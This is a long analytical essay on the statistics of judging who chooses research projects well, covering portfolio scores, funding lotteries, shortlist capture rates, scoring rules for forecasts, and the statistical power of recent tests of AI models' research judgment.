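These are good reasons to care about portfolios, but scoring whole portfolios doesn't make a better chooser easier to identify. The total payoff of n picks is n times their average, so it contains no more information about the expected payoff than the picks themselves. If the better chooser's picks are worth half a standard deviation more on average, the test takes 63 picks from each chooser, or three portfolios of 21.

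Someone who sees only the totals is worse off. Three totals per chooser give a poor estimate of the noise, so the power of a t-test falls from 80% to about 56%. They also can't take the logarithm of each payoff, which worked so well for lognormal payoffs. At a log-spread of 2, detecting a doubling with that method takes 131 picks per chooser. With only the totals of 100-pick portfolios, it takes six or seven portfolios by a rough calculation, or more than 600 picks.

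If picks are independent, counting the breakthroughs in each portfolio loses no information compared with scoring each pick separately. With hit rates of 1% for A and 2% for B, the test takes 23 portfolios of 100 from each chooser, the same 2,300 picks as before.

The yes-or-no score loses information because it treats a portfolio with five breakthroughs the same as a portfolio with one. The table shows how much this matters for portfolios of different sizes.

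| Picks per portfolio | A has at least one | B has at least one | Portfolios per chooser | Picks per chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 132 | 2,640 |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 67 | 3,350 |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 53 | 5,300 |
| 200 | 87% | 98% | 80 | 16,000 |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 1,200 | 600,000 |

Small portfolios rarely have more than one breakthrough, so the score loses little information. Very large portfolios nearly always have at least one, so the score can hardly distinguish the choosers.

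Sometimes one success is enough, as when several teams look for a vaccine against the same disease and a second vaccine would add little. We should then score a portfolio by its chance of at least one success, which we can still estimate from single picks. A chooser with hit rate h has a 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ chance of at least one breakthrough in n independent picks. For a 95% chance, A needs 299 picks and B needs 149.

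### Shared bets

That formula fails when picks depend on the same uncertain idea or instrument. Under the earlier correction for grouped observations, n picks whose outcomes have a correlation of c give an estimate of the average only as precise as one from n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent picks. At a correlation of 0.05, 100 picks are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Adding more picks to the same portfolio soon helps very little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/c, which is 20 here.

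Shared bets make it more likely that a portfolio will produce no breakthroughs, though they don't change the expected number. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered outcomes, a correlation of 0.05 cuts A's chance of at least one breakthrough in 100 picks from 63% to 30%, and B's from 87% to 51%. A funder who needs one success should therefore care how well a chooser spreads the bets, which a hit rate doesn't measure. Buzzacchi quotes Franzoni and colleagues' advice that panels should at least consider how the proposals they fund are correlated.

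Clustering can also reverse the ranking of the scores. With the same model and portfolios of 100, telling A from B takes about 138 portfolios from each if we count breakthroughs, but about 85 if we record only whether each portfolio had at least one. The yes-or-no score does better because a lucky cluster of breakthroughs counts only once. If we know which picks shared a bet, we can do better still by counting the separate lines of work that succeeded.

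Skill also makes a chooser's picks correlated, since everything a good chooser picks is a little more likely to succeed. We want to measure that correlation, while the correlation from a shared bet is noise. We can't tell the two apart within a single portfolio, because five breakthroughs in 100 picks might come from good judgment or from one fortunate idea that five projects shared.

We can separate them by looking at several portfolios from the same chooser, if each relies on different bets. Let s be the skill share and b the fraction of the variance that comes from bets shared within a portfolio. For K portfolios of m picks each,

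**reliability = s / (s + b/K + (1 − s − b)/(K × m))**

Suppose s is 0.0025, as in the earlier example of hit rates that vary around 1%, and b is 0.05. One portfolio of 100 picks then has a reliability of 0.04, compared with 0.20 if there were no shared bets. Adding more picks to that portfolio would never raise its reliability above 0.05. A reliability of one half takes 24 portfolios of 100, or 2,400 picks, compared with about 400 picks if there were no shared bets. Many small, unrelated portfolios are therefore better for evaluating a chooser than one large programme.

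### Why large portfolios still vary

Even without shared bets, luck doesn't average out quickly in a portfolio of very unequal payoffs. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, warned that this inequality makes it hard to hedge risk by holding many projects. Scherer and Harhoff likewise found from their eight data sets that a funder often has to support many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success, and that results still vary substantially even when the number of projects is large.

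The standard deviation of a portfolio's total, divided by its expected value, measures how much variability remains. For lognormal payoffs with a log-spread of 2, this ratio is 73% for a portfolio of 100 picks and 23% for 1,000. Reducing it to 10% takes about 5,400 picks, or about 52,000 at a log-spread of 2.5, which matches the German patents. If payoffs had a standard deviation of half their mean, 25 picks would be enough.

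This makes it risky to compare two totals directly. Suppose two equally good choosers each make 100 picks, again with a log-spread of 2. By a rough calculation, one total will be at least twice the other about a quarter of the time.

Pure power laws are worse. Scherer and colleagues note that when the tail index α is below 1, a funder can't count on reducing risk by forming ever-larger portfolios. The total of a large portfolio then averages 1/(1 − α) times its largest payoff, however many projects it contains. At an index of 0.65, roughly that of the six universities' licences, the total for a thousand projects would average only 2.9 times the largest payoff.

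It isn't clear that a public funder should mind this variability. As Buzzacchi points out, a granting agency produces public goods and doesn't depend on its returns the way an investment fund does. Society benefits from the work of many funders, so good results at others may offset a bad decade at one. The variability is then mainly a problem for whoever has to judge whether that one funder chose well.

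### When a total is the right target

A portfolio score is the right measure when the decision concerns the whole portfolio, such as whether to renew a programme or copy its methods. It is also right when projects affect one another's value, because scores for single picks miss those effects. Two rival designs for the same device may be worth little more than one, while a new instrument and a theory that explains its readings may be worth far more together than apart.

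But a badly designed total can lead to strange decisions. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados looked for the way to divide a budget that would score highest on researchers' later publication records. The best-scoring lottery funded only 5 of about 4,400 researchers. They attribute this to heavy tails and to past performance partly predicting future performance.

Their definition of the score seems a simpler explanation. They multiplied each researcher's share of the budget by that researcher's later percentile rank and added up the results, so doubling a grant always doubled its contribution. With no diminishing returns, it is always best to give the whole budget to whoever has the highest expected rank. This would be true even without heavy tails, which percentile ranks don't have. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados avoid the problem by penalizing concentration, which produces a "biased lottery" in which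 people with better records have better odds but everyone has some chance.

A group's total also doesn't show which members chose well. Suppose a committee's five members make equal numbers of picks, four with a hit rate of 1% and one with a hit rate of 2%, so the committee's rate is 1.2%. Showing that the committee beats a reference chooser with a rate of 1% takes about 42,700 picks from each side. The best member would make about 8,500 of the committee's picks, but testing that member alone takes only 2,300. Committees could make such tests possible by recording each member's choices before the group discusses them.

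### What evaluations of programmes measure

A programme's results depend on how it treats its projects as well as on how it chose them. The US agency ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy technology, gives its staff unusual freedom to select projects and has them actively manage the ones they select. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010 with other clean-technology start-ups, in a data set of 1,287 companies.

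The funded start-ups patented at about twice the rate of similar companies (95% range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjustment for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture funding. They showed no significant advantage in venture funding, survival, or being sold or listed on a stock market.

This portfolio looks good at inventing and ordinary at business, but the sample is too small to be sure. The funded start-ups raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as closely matched companies, nearly the same ratio as for patents. The range was 0.7 to 5.1, so the true effect could be a loss or a very large gain. Of the funded start-ups, 52% later raised venture capital, compared with 40% of other clean-technology companies. With only 25 funded companies, a simple test would detect a real difference of that size about a quarter of the time.

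Even 25 may overstate the evidence. Nine of the start-ups worked on energy storage, mostly because ARPA-E ran two battery programmes that year. If the market for new batteries had collapsed, over a third of the portfolio would have suffered together.

We also can't tell how much of the patenting advantage came from choosing. The agency's staff may have picked more inventive companies, or they may have helped and encouraged them to patent. Goldstein and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations without random assignment. Rejected applicants whom the agency had encouraged did much worse at raising money than the funded start-ups, which fits either explanation.

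Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, come closer to testing the choices themselves. ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers but lets its programme directors overrule them. Using proposals from 2009 to 2015, Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors had chosen about half of the funded projects despite low scores. The directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

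On short-term measures, the projects with low scores did as well on average as the others. The directors may have recognized good projects that reviewers had underrated. Or the reviewers' scores may have had little relation to results, in which case picking low-scoring proposals at random would have worked equally well. The purpose of giving directors this freedom is to produce more breakthroughs, and short-term measures can't show which group will produce more of them.

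The best-known study of a whole programme covers the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research that supports scientists for at least five years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group drawn from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the HHMI scientists. They estimated that an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

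The HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of riskier bets. But if total output rose by 39%, flops were no more common per paper than before. By the same rough division, top papers became about 40% more common per paper. This looks more like a general improvement than a wider spread of outcomes.

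The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that the model would work as well outside the narrow elite that HHMI funds. Unmeasured differences could have exaggerated the effect, because HHMI chose its scientists partly by reviewing their plans in depth, and the weighting could not fully account for that.

Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know what HHMI's support does for a scientist, so they tried to remove the effect of HHMI having chosen better people. For our purposes, that effect would be part of the answer, and we would have to remove the effect of the support instead. Even a perfect estimate of what the support does wouldn't show whether HHMI chooses well.

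The same is true of Howell (2014), one of the more convincing studies of research grants, which used rankings of applicants for small-business grants from the US Department of Energy to compare companies close to the cutoff for funding. A grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. To detect that difference, a simple comparison would need about 240 companies in each group, nearly ten times the number of ARPA-E start-ups. Because the design relies on companies just above and just below the cutoff being very similar, it provides almost no evidence about whether the ranking was any good.

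### Funding lotteries

A lottery makes a fair comparison possible because chance decides which proposals get the money. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, has published a worked example of how large such a trial must be. In the example, from *Power Calculations* by Leier and Smith, a hypothetical agency receives 700 proposals a year and can fund about 200. It rejects the weakest 200, sets aside 10 that it must fund, and draws lots among the other 490. Over five years, 2,450 proposals enter the draw.

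They want to detect whether a grant leads to 1.25 more papers over five years. This takes 2,160 proposals if they can adjust for detailed characteristics of the researchers, including earlier publications, because that adjustment reduces the standard deviation of later output from 15.7 papers to 9.7. With a cruder adjustment it takes 4,016 proposals, more than the agency has. With no adjustment, the same formula gives about 5,700.

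Papers are also much easier to count than breakthroughs. Suppose 2% of the funded proposals led to breakthroughs and 1% of the unfunded ones did. With all 2,450 proposals and ten years of awards and follow-up, the trial would detect this doubling only about 54% of the time.

Some real lotteries are large enough for the easier test. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, received over 1,100 applications in a recent round, and about 60% of applicants typically enter its draw. At that rate, its draws would reach 2,160 applicants in just over three rounds. Others are far smaller. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a New Zealand lottery to compare winners and non-winners among 88 researchers, followed for an average of 3.8 years. If the groups were about equal in size, such a study could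 reliably detect only differences of at least 0.6 standard deviations. With Leier and Smith's lower standard deviation, that is nearly six extra papers in five years.

All these trials compare winners with losers, so they too measure the effect of money. To test the choosers, we should compare projects chosen by a committee with projects chosen by lottery. In Leier and Smith's example, the agency would have 50 "must fund" projects and about 1,000 lottery winners after five years. If the committee's favourites reached the top tenth of results twice as often as the lottery winners, the comparison would have a bit less than a 60% chance of detecting the difference. It would be almost useless for rarer breakthroughs, because even with a hit rate of 2% the 50 favourites would produce only one on average.

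A better design would divide the acceptable proposals at random into two equal pools. The committee would choose projects from one pool, and a lottery would choose them from the other. Both sets of projects should receive the same support. If the lottery's hit rate is 1% and the committee's is 2%, the trial needs about 2,300 awards from each pool. An agency that makes 200 awards a year would need about 23 years to make all 4,600, plus time for follow-up.

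Most funding calls are much smaller. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, give the example of a call with 100 applications, which provides 400 reviews to study but only 10 awards. The trial would take 460 calls of that size. They note that exceptional advances would require a long timescale and large numbers, and suggest that funders run larger experiments together.

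The results could also depend on how risky each set of projects is. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which draws lots among proposals that a jury considers fundable. Citations varied significantly more among its projects than among those funded by conventional grants, and about a quarter of award holders said they had missed their original goals. The lottery may not be the cause, because the programme also asks for risky ideas and gives smaller, shorter grants. But if projects chosen by lottery do vary more, a committee's choices could average more citations and still include fewer breakthroughs.

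A lower threshold would make the trial much more practical. If success means reaching the top tenth of results, detecting a doubling takes about 200 awards from each pool, which the agency with 200 awards a year could make in two years. It would then know whether its committee is much better than chance at finding good projects, though perhaps not whether it is any better at finding great ones.

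## Ranking the same pool of projects

A trial with separate pools for the committee and the lottery has an extra source of luck, because one pool may contain better proposals. We could instead ask every chooser to rank the same fixed pool before anyone knows the outcomes. Each submits a shortlist of an agreed length, and years later we score it by its capture rate, the fraction of the pool's breakthroughs that made the shortlist.

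When everyone ranks the same pool, nobody gains from seeing better proposals or from working in a field or period in which papers collected more citations. Differences in execution don't affect the comparison either, because the same people carry out each project no matter who shortlisted it. But the design tests only how well people choose from a list, so it doesn't measure a talent for thinking of new problems.

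### How many breakthroughs a pool needs

Suppose a pool of 1,000 projects yields 10 breakthroughs and each chooser shortlists 100 projects. A random shortlist contains one breakthrough on average. It contains three or more 7% of the time and four or more 1.2% of the time, so a chooser needs at least four to do significantly better than chance.

| True capture rate | Chance of capturing at least 4 of 10 | Breakthroughs needed for 80% power |
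|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 94 |
| 30% | 35% | 29 |
| 40% | 62% | 16 |
| 50% | 83% | 10 |

Ten breakthroughs are enough to identify a very good chooser, but not one who is only twice as good as chance. The last column uses an exact test, whereas the usual bell-curve formula gives about 85 breakthroughs for a capture rate of 20%.

In this pool, chooser A's hit rate of 1% is no better than chance, and chooser B's hit rate of 2% corresponds to a capture rate of 20%. Showing that B beats chance takes a pool of about 9,400 projects, with 940 on B's shortlist. Without a shared pool, it would take about 980 picks to show that B beats a fixed benchmark of 1%, so sharing a pool hardly makes each pick more informative. The advantage of sharing is that any number of choosers can rank the same projects, and ranking a project costs far less than funding it.

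Testing many choosers still requires a correction. With 20 choosers, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from four breakthroughs to six, which a chooser with a capture rate of 50% reaches only 38% of the time. Breakthroughs that depend on the same bet are also weaker evidence than independent ones, as in portfolios.

*An iterative compound screening contest method for identifying target protein inhibitors* describes a similar case in drug discovery, a contest in which groups proposed compounds that might block a protein. Tests of 1,991 compounds found exactly ten hits. One group had proposed seven of them. A group whose compounds were no better than average would do that about once in 25,000 tries. Chance could explain the results of the groups with two hits and one hit.

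Results from a Nigerian business competition are less encouraging. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compares judges' scores for business plans with the firms' results in a survey three years later. In groups of about 210 firms, the judges' highest-scoring tenth included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth by profits or employment. Statistical models based on the entrepreneurs' characteristics typically identified about 20% of these firms, and the best model identified a third.

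These groups had only 21 top firms each, so a method would need to capture six of them, or 29%, to do significantly better than chance. A method with a true capture rate of 20% would do that less than a quarter of the time. The judges may have had some skill, with too few top firms to detect it. The best model's result would be significant if it had been the only one tested, but it was the best of many.

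### Weighting breakthroughs by value

The capture rate counts all breakthroughs equally. Value-weighted capture, the fraction of the breakthroughs' total value that comes from projects on the shortlist, is closer to what a funder cares about, but a single project can determine the result.

Suppose one of the ten breakthroughs is worth $300 million and the other nine are worth $10 million each. A chooser who picks the largest but none of the others gets 77% of the value, and one who picks the other nine but misses the largest gets 23%. The second chooser has given far stronger evidence of skill despite the lower score, because a random shortlist has a one in ten chance of including the largest but only about a one in a billion chance of including all the other nine.

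A simple formula shows how much information is left:

**effective number of breakthroughs = (sum of values)² / (sum of squared values)**

Here it gives 1.7, so the value-weighted score is as noisy as a capture rate based on fewer than two equally valuable breakthroughs. This example isn't extreme, because if payoffs follow a power law with an index of 0.65, ten breakthroughs together are worth, on average, only about 2.2 times as much as the largest one.

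McKenzie and Sansone calculated a similar score, the total profits of the firms each method would have picked. The judges' picks earned twice as much as random picks among firms that hadn't won a grant, but less than random picks among the winners. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped, so a few very profitable firms may explain this reversal.

### Scoring forecasts of success

A shortlist also discards most of the information in a ranking, since first place counts the same as hundredth. Suppose a chooser's shortlist includes 30% of breakthroughs, with half of those in the top ten places. By a rough calculation, taking those positions into account would halve the number of breakthroughs needed to show that the chooser beats chance.

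One way to use it is to ask for each project's probability of becoming a breakthrough and score the forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The two best-known proper rules treat rare events very differently:

- The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a breakthrough and 0 otherwise.
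- The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

In the pool of 1,000, the chooser with a capture rate of 50% identifies 100 projects that each have a 5% chance of success, while the other 900 each have a 0.56% chance. Forecasting these probabilities instead of 1% for every project improves the expected Brier score by only 1.8% but the expected log score by 9.3%.

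The Brier score can even reward someone who ignores rare successes. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%, where a forecast of zero has a better expected score than a forecast of 25%. In general, zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. If our chooser found the right 100 projects but gave them each 12% instead of 5%, someone who forecast zero for the whole pool would have a better expected Brier score. On the log score, the chooser would still beat a forecast of 1% for everything.

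*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it does here. But the log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts zero for something that then happens. Even a forecast of 1 in 100,000 for one project that becomes a breakthrough would lower a chooser's score by more than the expected gain from forecasting the other 999 projects well. A chooser can also rank projects perfectly and still score badly because all the probabilities are too high. If we only want to compare rankings, we can assign a probability to each rank in advance and use the same probabilities for every chooser.

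Neither rule makes up for a shortage of events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considered 10,000 places and periods, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and compared the correct forecast with one a third as high. With ten earthquakes expected, the correct forecast was significantly ahead 21% of the time on the Brier score and 30% on the log score. Nearly all the other cases were inconclusive.

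They also proved that a score based on betting for a shared pot is not proper with three or more forecasters. If the others' forecasts are too high on average, a forecaster can gain by forecasting below the true probability. Making choosers bet against one another could therefore reward them for being contrary.

### When two choosers mostly agree

Only a breakthrough on exactly one of the two shortlists helps tell the choosers apart. If the choosers are equally good, such a breakthrough is equally likely to be on either list. So we can apply the coin-toss test from earlier to these breakthroughs and ignore all other projects, including breakthroughs on both lists or neither. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

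Suppose two shortlists of 100 share 80 projects, so each has 20 that the other lacks. If four of the pool's ten breakthroughs are among the shared projects, B would be significantly ahead only if its list also included the other six, which would give B all ten and A four.

The effect of overlap on the number of picks needed depends on where the choosers differ. If A's contested picks succeed 1% of the time and B's 2%, each pair of shortlists yields 0.6 contested breakthroughs on average. Reaching the 72 that the exact test requires takes 120 pairs of shortlists, or 12,000 picks per chooser. Of those, 2,400 are contested, which is about the number of picks each chooser needed when they shared none.

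If instead 2% of all B's picks succeed and 1% of A's do, the entire difference must come from the contested fifth. If the shared projects and A's contested picks each succeed 1% of the time, B's contested picks must succeed 6% of the time. The test then needs about 15 breakthroughs among the contested picks, which takes roughly 1,100 picks from each chooser. That is fewer than the 2,300 each would need if they chose separately, because the shared picks no longer add noise to the comparison.

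Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, use real data to show how much the overlap between two shortlists matters. They compared computer programs that ranked about 3,200 compounds by how likely they were to bind to a protein; 85 of the compounds did. With a shortlist of 321, a method that combined two programs found five more of the 85 than the better program did alone. A test that ignored the overlap between the two shortlists gave a standard error of 0.061 for the difference in the share of the 85 found, and a p-value of 0.33. Allowing for the overlap reduced these to 0.025 and 0.02.

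But the second p-value is probably too low. The standard errors for McNemar's test imply that only five successful compounds were on one list and not the other, and all five were on the combined method's list. A split of five to none has an exact p-value of 0.06. Ash and Hughes-Oliver's correction for making nine comparisons also raises their p-value to 0.06.

The length of the shortlist also mattered. With a shortlist of 321, the weaker program was clearly worse than the other two methods, but with a shortlist of 32, no difference remained significant after correction. We should therefore fix the length before seeing any results, as we would the threshold for a breakthrough.

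### The projects nobody chose

Chemists can test every compound in a pool, but no funder supports every proposal. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem of selective labels, where we see outcomes only for cases an earlier decision selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Likewise, if a funder rejects a proposal that another chooser ranked first, we may never learn who was right.

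A further problem in research is that being chosen brings money and attention, which make success more likely. Suppose a funder picks 100 of 1,000 equally promising projects at random, and its support triples their chance of a breakthrough. Those 100 will produce a quarter of all the breakthroughs. Anyone who correctly guessed the funder's picks would have a capture rate of 25%, two and a half times the chance level, without any ability to judge research.

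The Nigerian competition shows how misleading this can be. Three years later, 93.6% of the winners had operating businesses, compared with 58.4% of the others, but that gap is weak evidence of the judges' skill. The winners had received grants averaging almost $50,000, and the organizers had drawn 720 of the roughly 1,200 winners at random. When McKenzie and Sansone looked at winners and non-winners separately, the judges' scores didn't predict survival in either group.

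*Does peer review choose the best science?*, the initial analysis of NIH scores described earlier, covers only funded grants so that it compares projects that received the same treatment. This is a sensible precaution, but it means we can't use the analysis to estimate how many breakthroughs the reviewers turned away.

### Pools that others pursue anyway

Papers submitted to journals and conferences avoid much of this problem, because the work is already done and authors can publish it elsewhere. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) studied the 1,678 papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The conference accepted 414, and the researchers traced 680 of the 1,264 it rejected. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

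That miss is weak evidence about the reviewers. They accepted two of the three most cited papers, and accepting 414 of the 1,094 traced papers at random would do at least that well about a third of the time. Reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of 0.22 with later citations (on a logarithmic scale) among the rejected papers, and no significant correlation among the accepted ones. The reviewers may be better at recognizing weak papers than at telling good ones apart.

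People can misread such misses as evidence of incompetence. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* describes a study of 1,008 articles submitted to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rejected articles later appeared elsewhere. The journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles. But choosing 62 of the 819 published articles at random would also miss all 14 about a third of the time. The result is evidence against great skill, because editors with a capture rate of 30% would miss all 14 less than 1% of the time.

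Economists Card and DellaVigna found better evidence of skill by using the fact that economics papers often circulate as drafts before publication. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Better reviews predicted more citations even among rejected papers, so publication in the journal can't explain the whole relationship.

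Publication can still affect citations, and a rejected author may give up or revise the paper, so keeping the rankings secret is safer. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* examined 251 experts' ratings of 537 young companies. The founders never saw the ratings. The experts could tell better companies from worse ones beyond what the written summaries stated, but only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. A chooser's skill in one field may therefore be poor evidence of skill in another.

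We can also learn what happens to some rejected projects when another funder supports them. *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* describes how Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed 120 applications that NIH had declined and supported four. This may be a good way to find neglected projects, but four hand-picked cases can't show whether NIH was wrong about the other 116.

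With more funders, statistical methods can use their disagreements to estimate the missing outcomes. If two funders see similar proposals and one is more generous, its extra picks show how the kind of proposals the stricter one rejects turn out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) identifies when such data can fully determine how accurate a new chooser would be, and concludes that the required assumptions are too strong.

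### Random assignment and old pools

A funder could instead have two choosers rank the pool. It would treat the projects they agree on as usual, then draw lots among the ones they disagree on, funding equal numbers from each chooser's picks. Since all the projects in the comparison get the same support, any lasting difference between the two groups should reflect the choosers' judgment.

Leier and Smith point out that applicants who lose a funding lottery may find money elsewhere. That isn't a problem here, because the comparison doesn't include unfunded projects. But the funder would still need to support about 2,400 contested projects from each chooser to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%.

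The US government's 2009 economic stimulus created a similar experiment by giving NIH enough extra money to fund projects that had narrowly missed the cut. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) found that the publication impact per dollar of these projects was 13.8% lower than that of regularly funded projects. The regular projects were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce papers in the top 5% by citations. This suggests that NIH selected projects with some skill, although the differences almost disappeared after adjustment for factors such as team size and recent grant money. The comparison covers only near misses, so it can't show how many breakthroughs were among the proposals that scored badly.

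Such experiments can be very small. Gowder summarizes a study of NIH's small-business awards that compared 19 stimulus-funded projects with 479 regular ones and found similar results on most measures. With 19 projects in one group, a test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so the study is weak evidence that the original ranking was useless.

The quickest option is to have choosers rank an old pool whose outcomes we already know, with all later information withheld. However, people may recognize famous projects, and a language model's training data may include the results. The original decisions also affected the outcomes, so it is better to rank accepted and rejected projects separately.

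For example, choosers could rank the 680 traced papers that NeurIPS rejected. If success means reaching the top tenth by citations, the pool contains 68 successes, enough for a roughly two-in-three probability of detecting a capture rate twice that expected by chance. Only about seven papers would count as successes if the threshold were the top hundredth.

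## Quick tests of AI research judgment

Researchers have recently built tests that score an AI model's judgment of research within hours or days. In most of them, the model picks the better of two projects. The tests score its answers against early indicators, such as experts' opinions, results on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods), citations, or what other researchers did next, rather than against the projects' payoff.

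### Agreement with experts

For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals. Ten experienced AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Researchers outside that discussion shared the scorer's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

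It takes about 194 independent pairs to show that a model with a true accuracy of 60% does better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a test can reliably detect only accuracies of about 64% or more. Fable 5's range of about 10 points either way just reaches 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and Fable 5 was the best of many models. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right.

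The pairs also aren't independent, because they use only 50 proposals, and some appear in as many as ten pairs. A model that misjudges one of those can get several pairs wrong. Suppose a judge gives each proposal one random score, and each proposal is either always or never the preferred one in its pairs. The results for two pairs that share a proposal then have a correlation of one third. By a rough calculation, the 92 pairs contain about as much information as 33 independent ones, which could reliably detect only an accuracy of about 74% or higher.

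A few pairs had a large effect on the result. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got about four of the other 18 right. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

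The human figure of 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. The two-point gap also excludes close comparisons, such as between a proposal rated 5 and one rated 4, which would matter most to a funder choosing among its best applications.

Even perfect agreement with experts couldn't show that a model judges research better than they do. Suppose the experts' labels are right about which project would be more successful 75% of the time. A judge who was always right would score 75%, slightly less than the human researchers' 77%, and one who copied the experts' labels, mistakes included, would score 100%. Experts who follow the same fashions could also agree 77% of the time and still do no better than chance at predicting which project would be more successful.

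Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) showed eight models existing research and asked which direction to pursue next. The models often preferred a different direction from the one the original authors recommended, and many of these preferences stayed the same when the options were reordered. The models' judgment may be worse or better than the authors', and we would need results from both directions to tell.

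### What pairwise accuracy implies

Suppose for now that a test did measure payoff. If the logarithms of payoffs follow a bell curve, and a judge's scores follow one too and have a correlation of r with those logarithms, then the differences within pairs also have a correlation of r. The judge is right when both differences have the same sign, which gives

**accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π**

An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a correlation of 0.31, and 77% implies 0.75.

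The earlier formula for the top tenth's share of total value also gives the share in the judge's top tenth if we replace the log-spread σ with r × σ. Multiplying that share by ten gives the average payoff of the judge's picks as a multiple of the pool's average. The table uses σ = 2.

| Pairwise accuracy | Independent pairs needed to tell it from guessing | Correlation | Judge's top tenth ÷ pool average | Share of the top hundredth captured |
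|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 0.16 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 60% | 194 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 70% | 47 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 63% |
| 77% | 25 | 0.75 | 5.9 | 85% |

By this calculation, following a judge who is right only 60% of the time would give a funder two and a half times the payoff of choosing at random. We can't conclude that Fable 5's judgment would be as valuable, because *TASTE* measures agreement with experts and leaves out the close calls.

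The calculation also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the best projects as among the rest. Suppose a judge can tell whether a project is in the better half of the pool but can't rank projects within either half. The judge correctly orders every pair that spans the two halves and half of the other pairs, for an accuracy of 75%. This judge's top tenth is a random sample of the better half, so its projects are worth on average only 1.95 times the pool average, while the formula would give 5.5 times.

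Random pairs would hardly reveal this problem. Only about 2% of them include a project from the top 1%, so a test with 92 pairs would contain about two such pairs.

Leaving out close pairs raises accuracy even if the judge is no better. A judge who is right on 60% of random pairs would be right on about 73% of pairs whose log payoffs differ by at least two standard deviations. The formula would then overstate the judge's skill, because it applies only to random pairs.

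### Predicting benchmark results

Some tests use the results of real experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two methods from the same paper and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with a tool for searching earlier papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

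The comparison with people used only 45 pairs, all about language models. The system got 29 right (64.4%), and a majority vote of five specialists got 22 right (48.9%). That lead would be statistically significant only if one side was right and the other wrong on nine pairs or fewer. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect about 23 such pairs. The system's score is also not significantly better than guessing. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would judge a project they were seriously considering.

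The scoring makes it hard to tell how much of the system's improvement came from better judgment, because training may also have made its answers more consistent. Wen and colleagues asked models about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. But if it changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of the rest.

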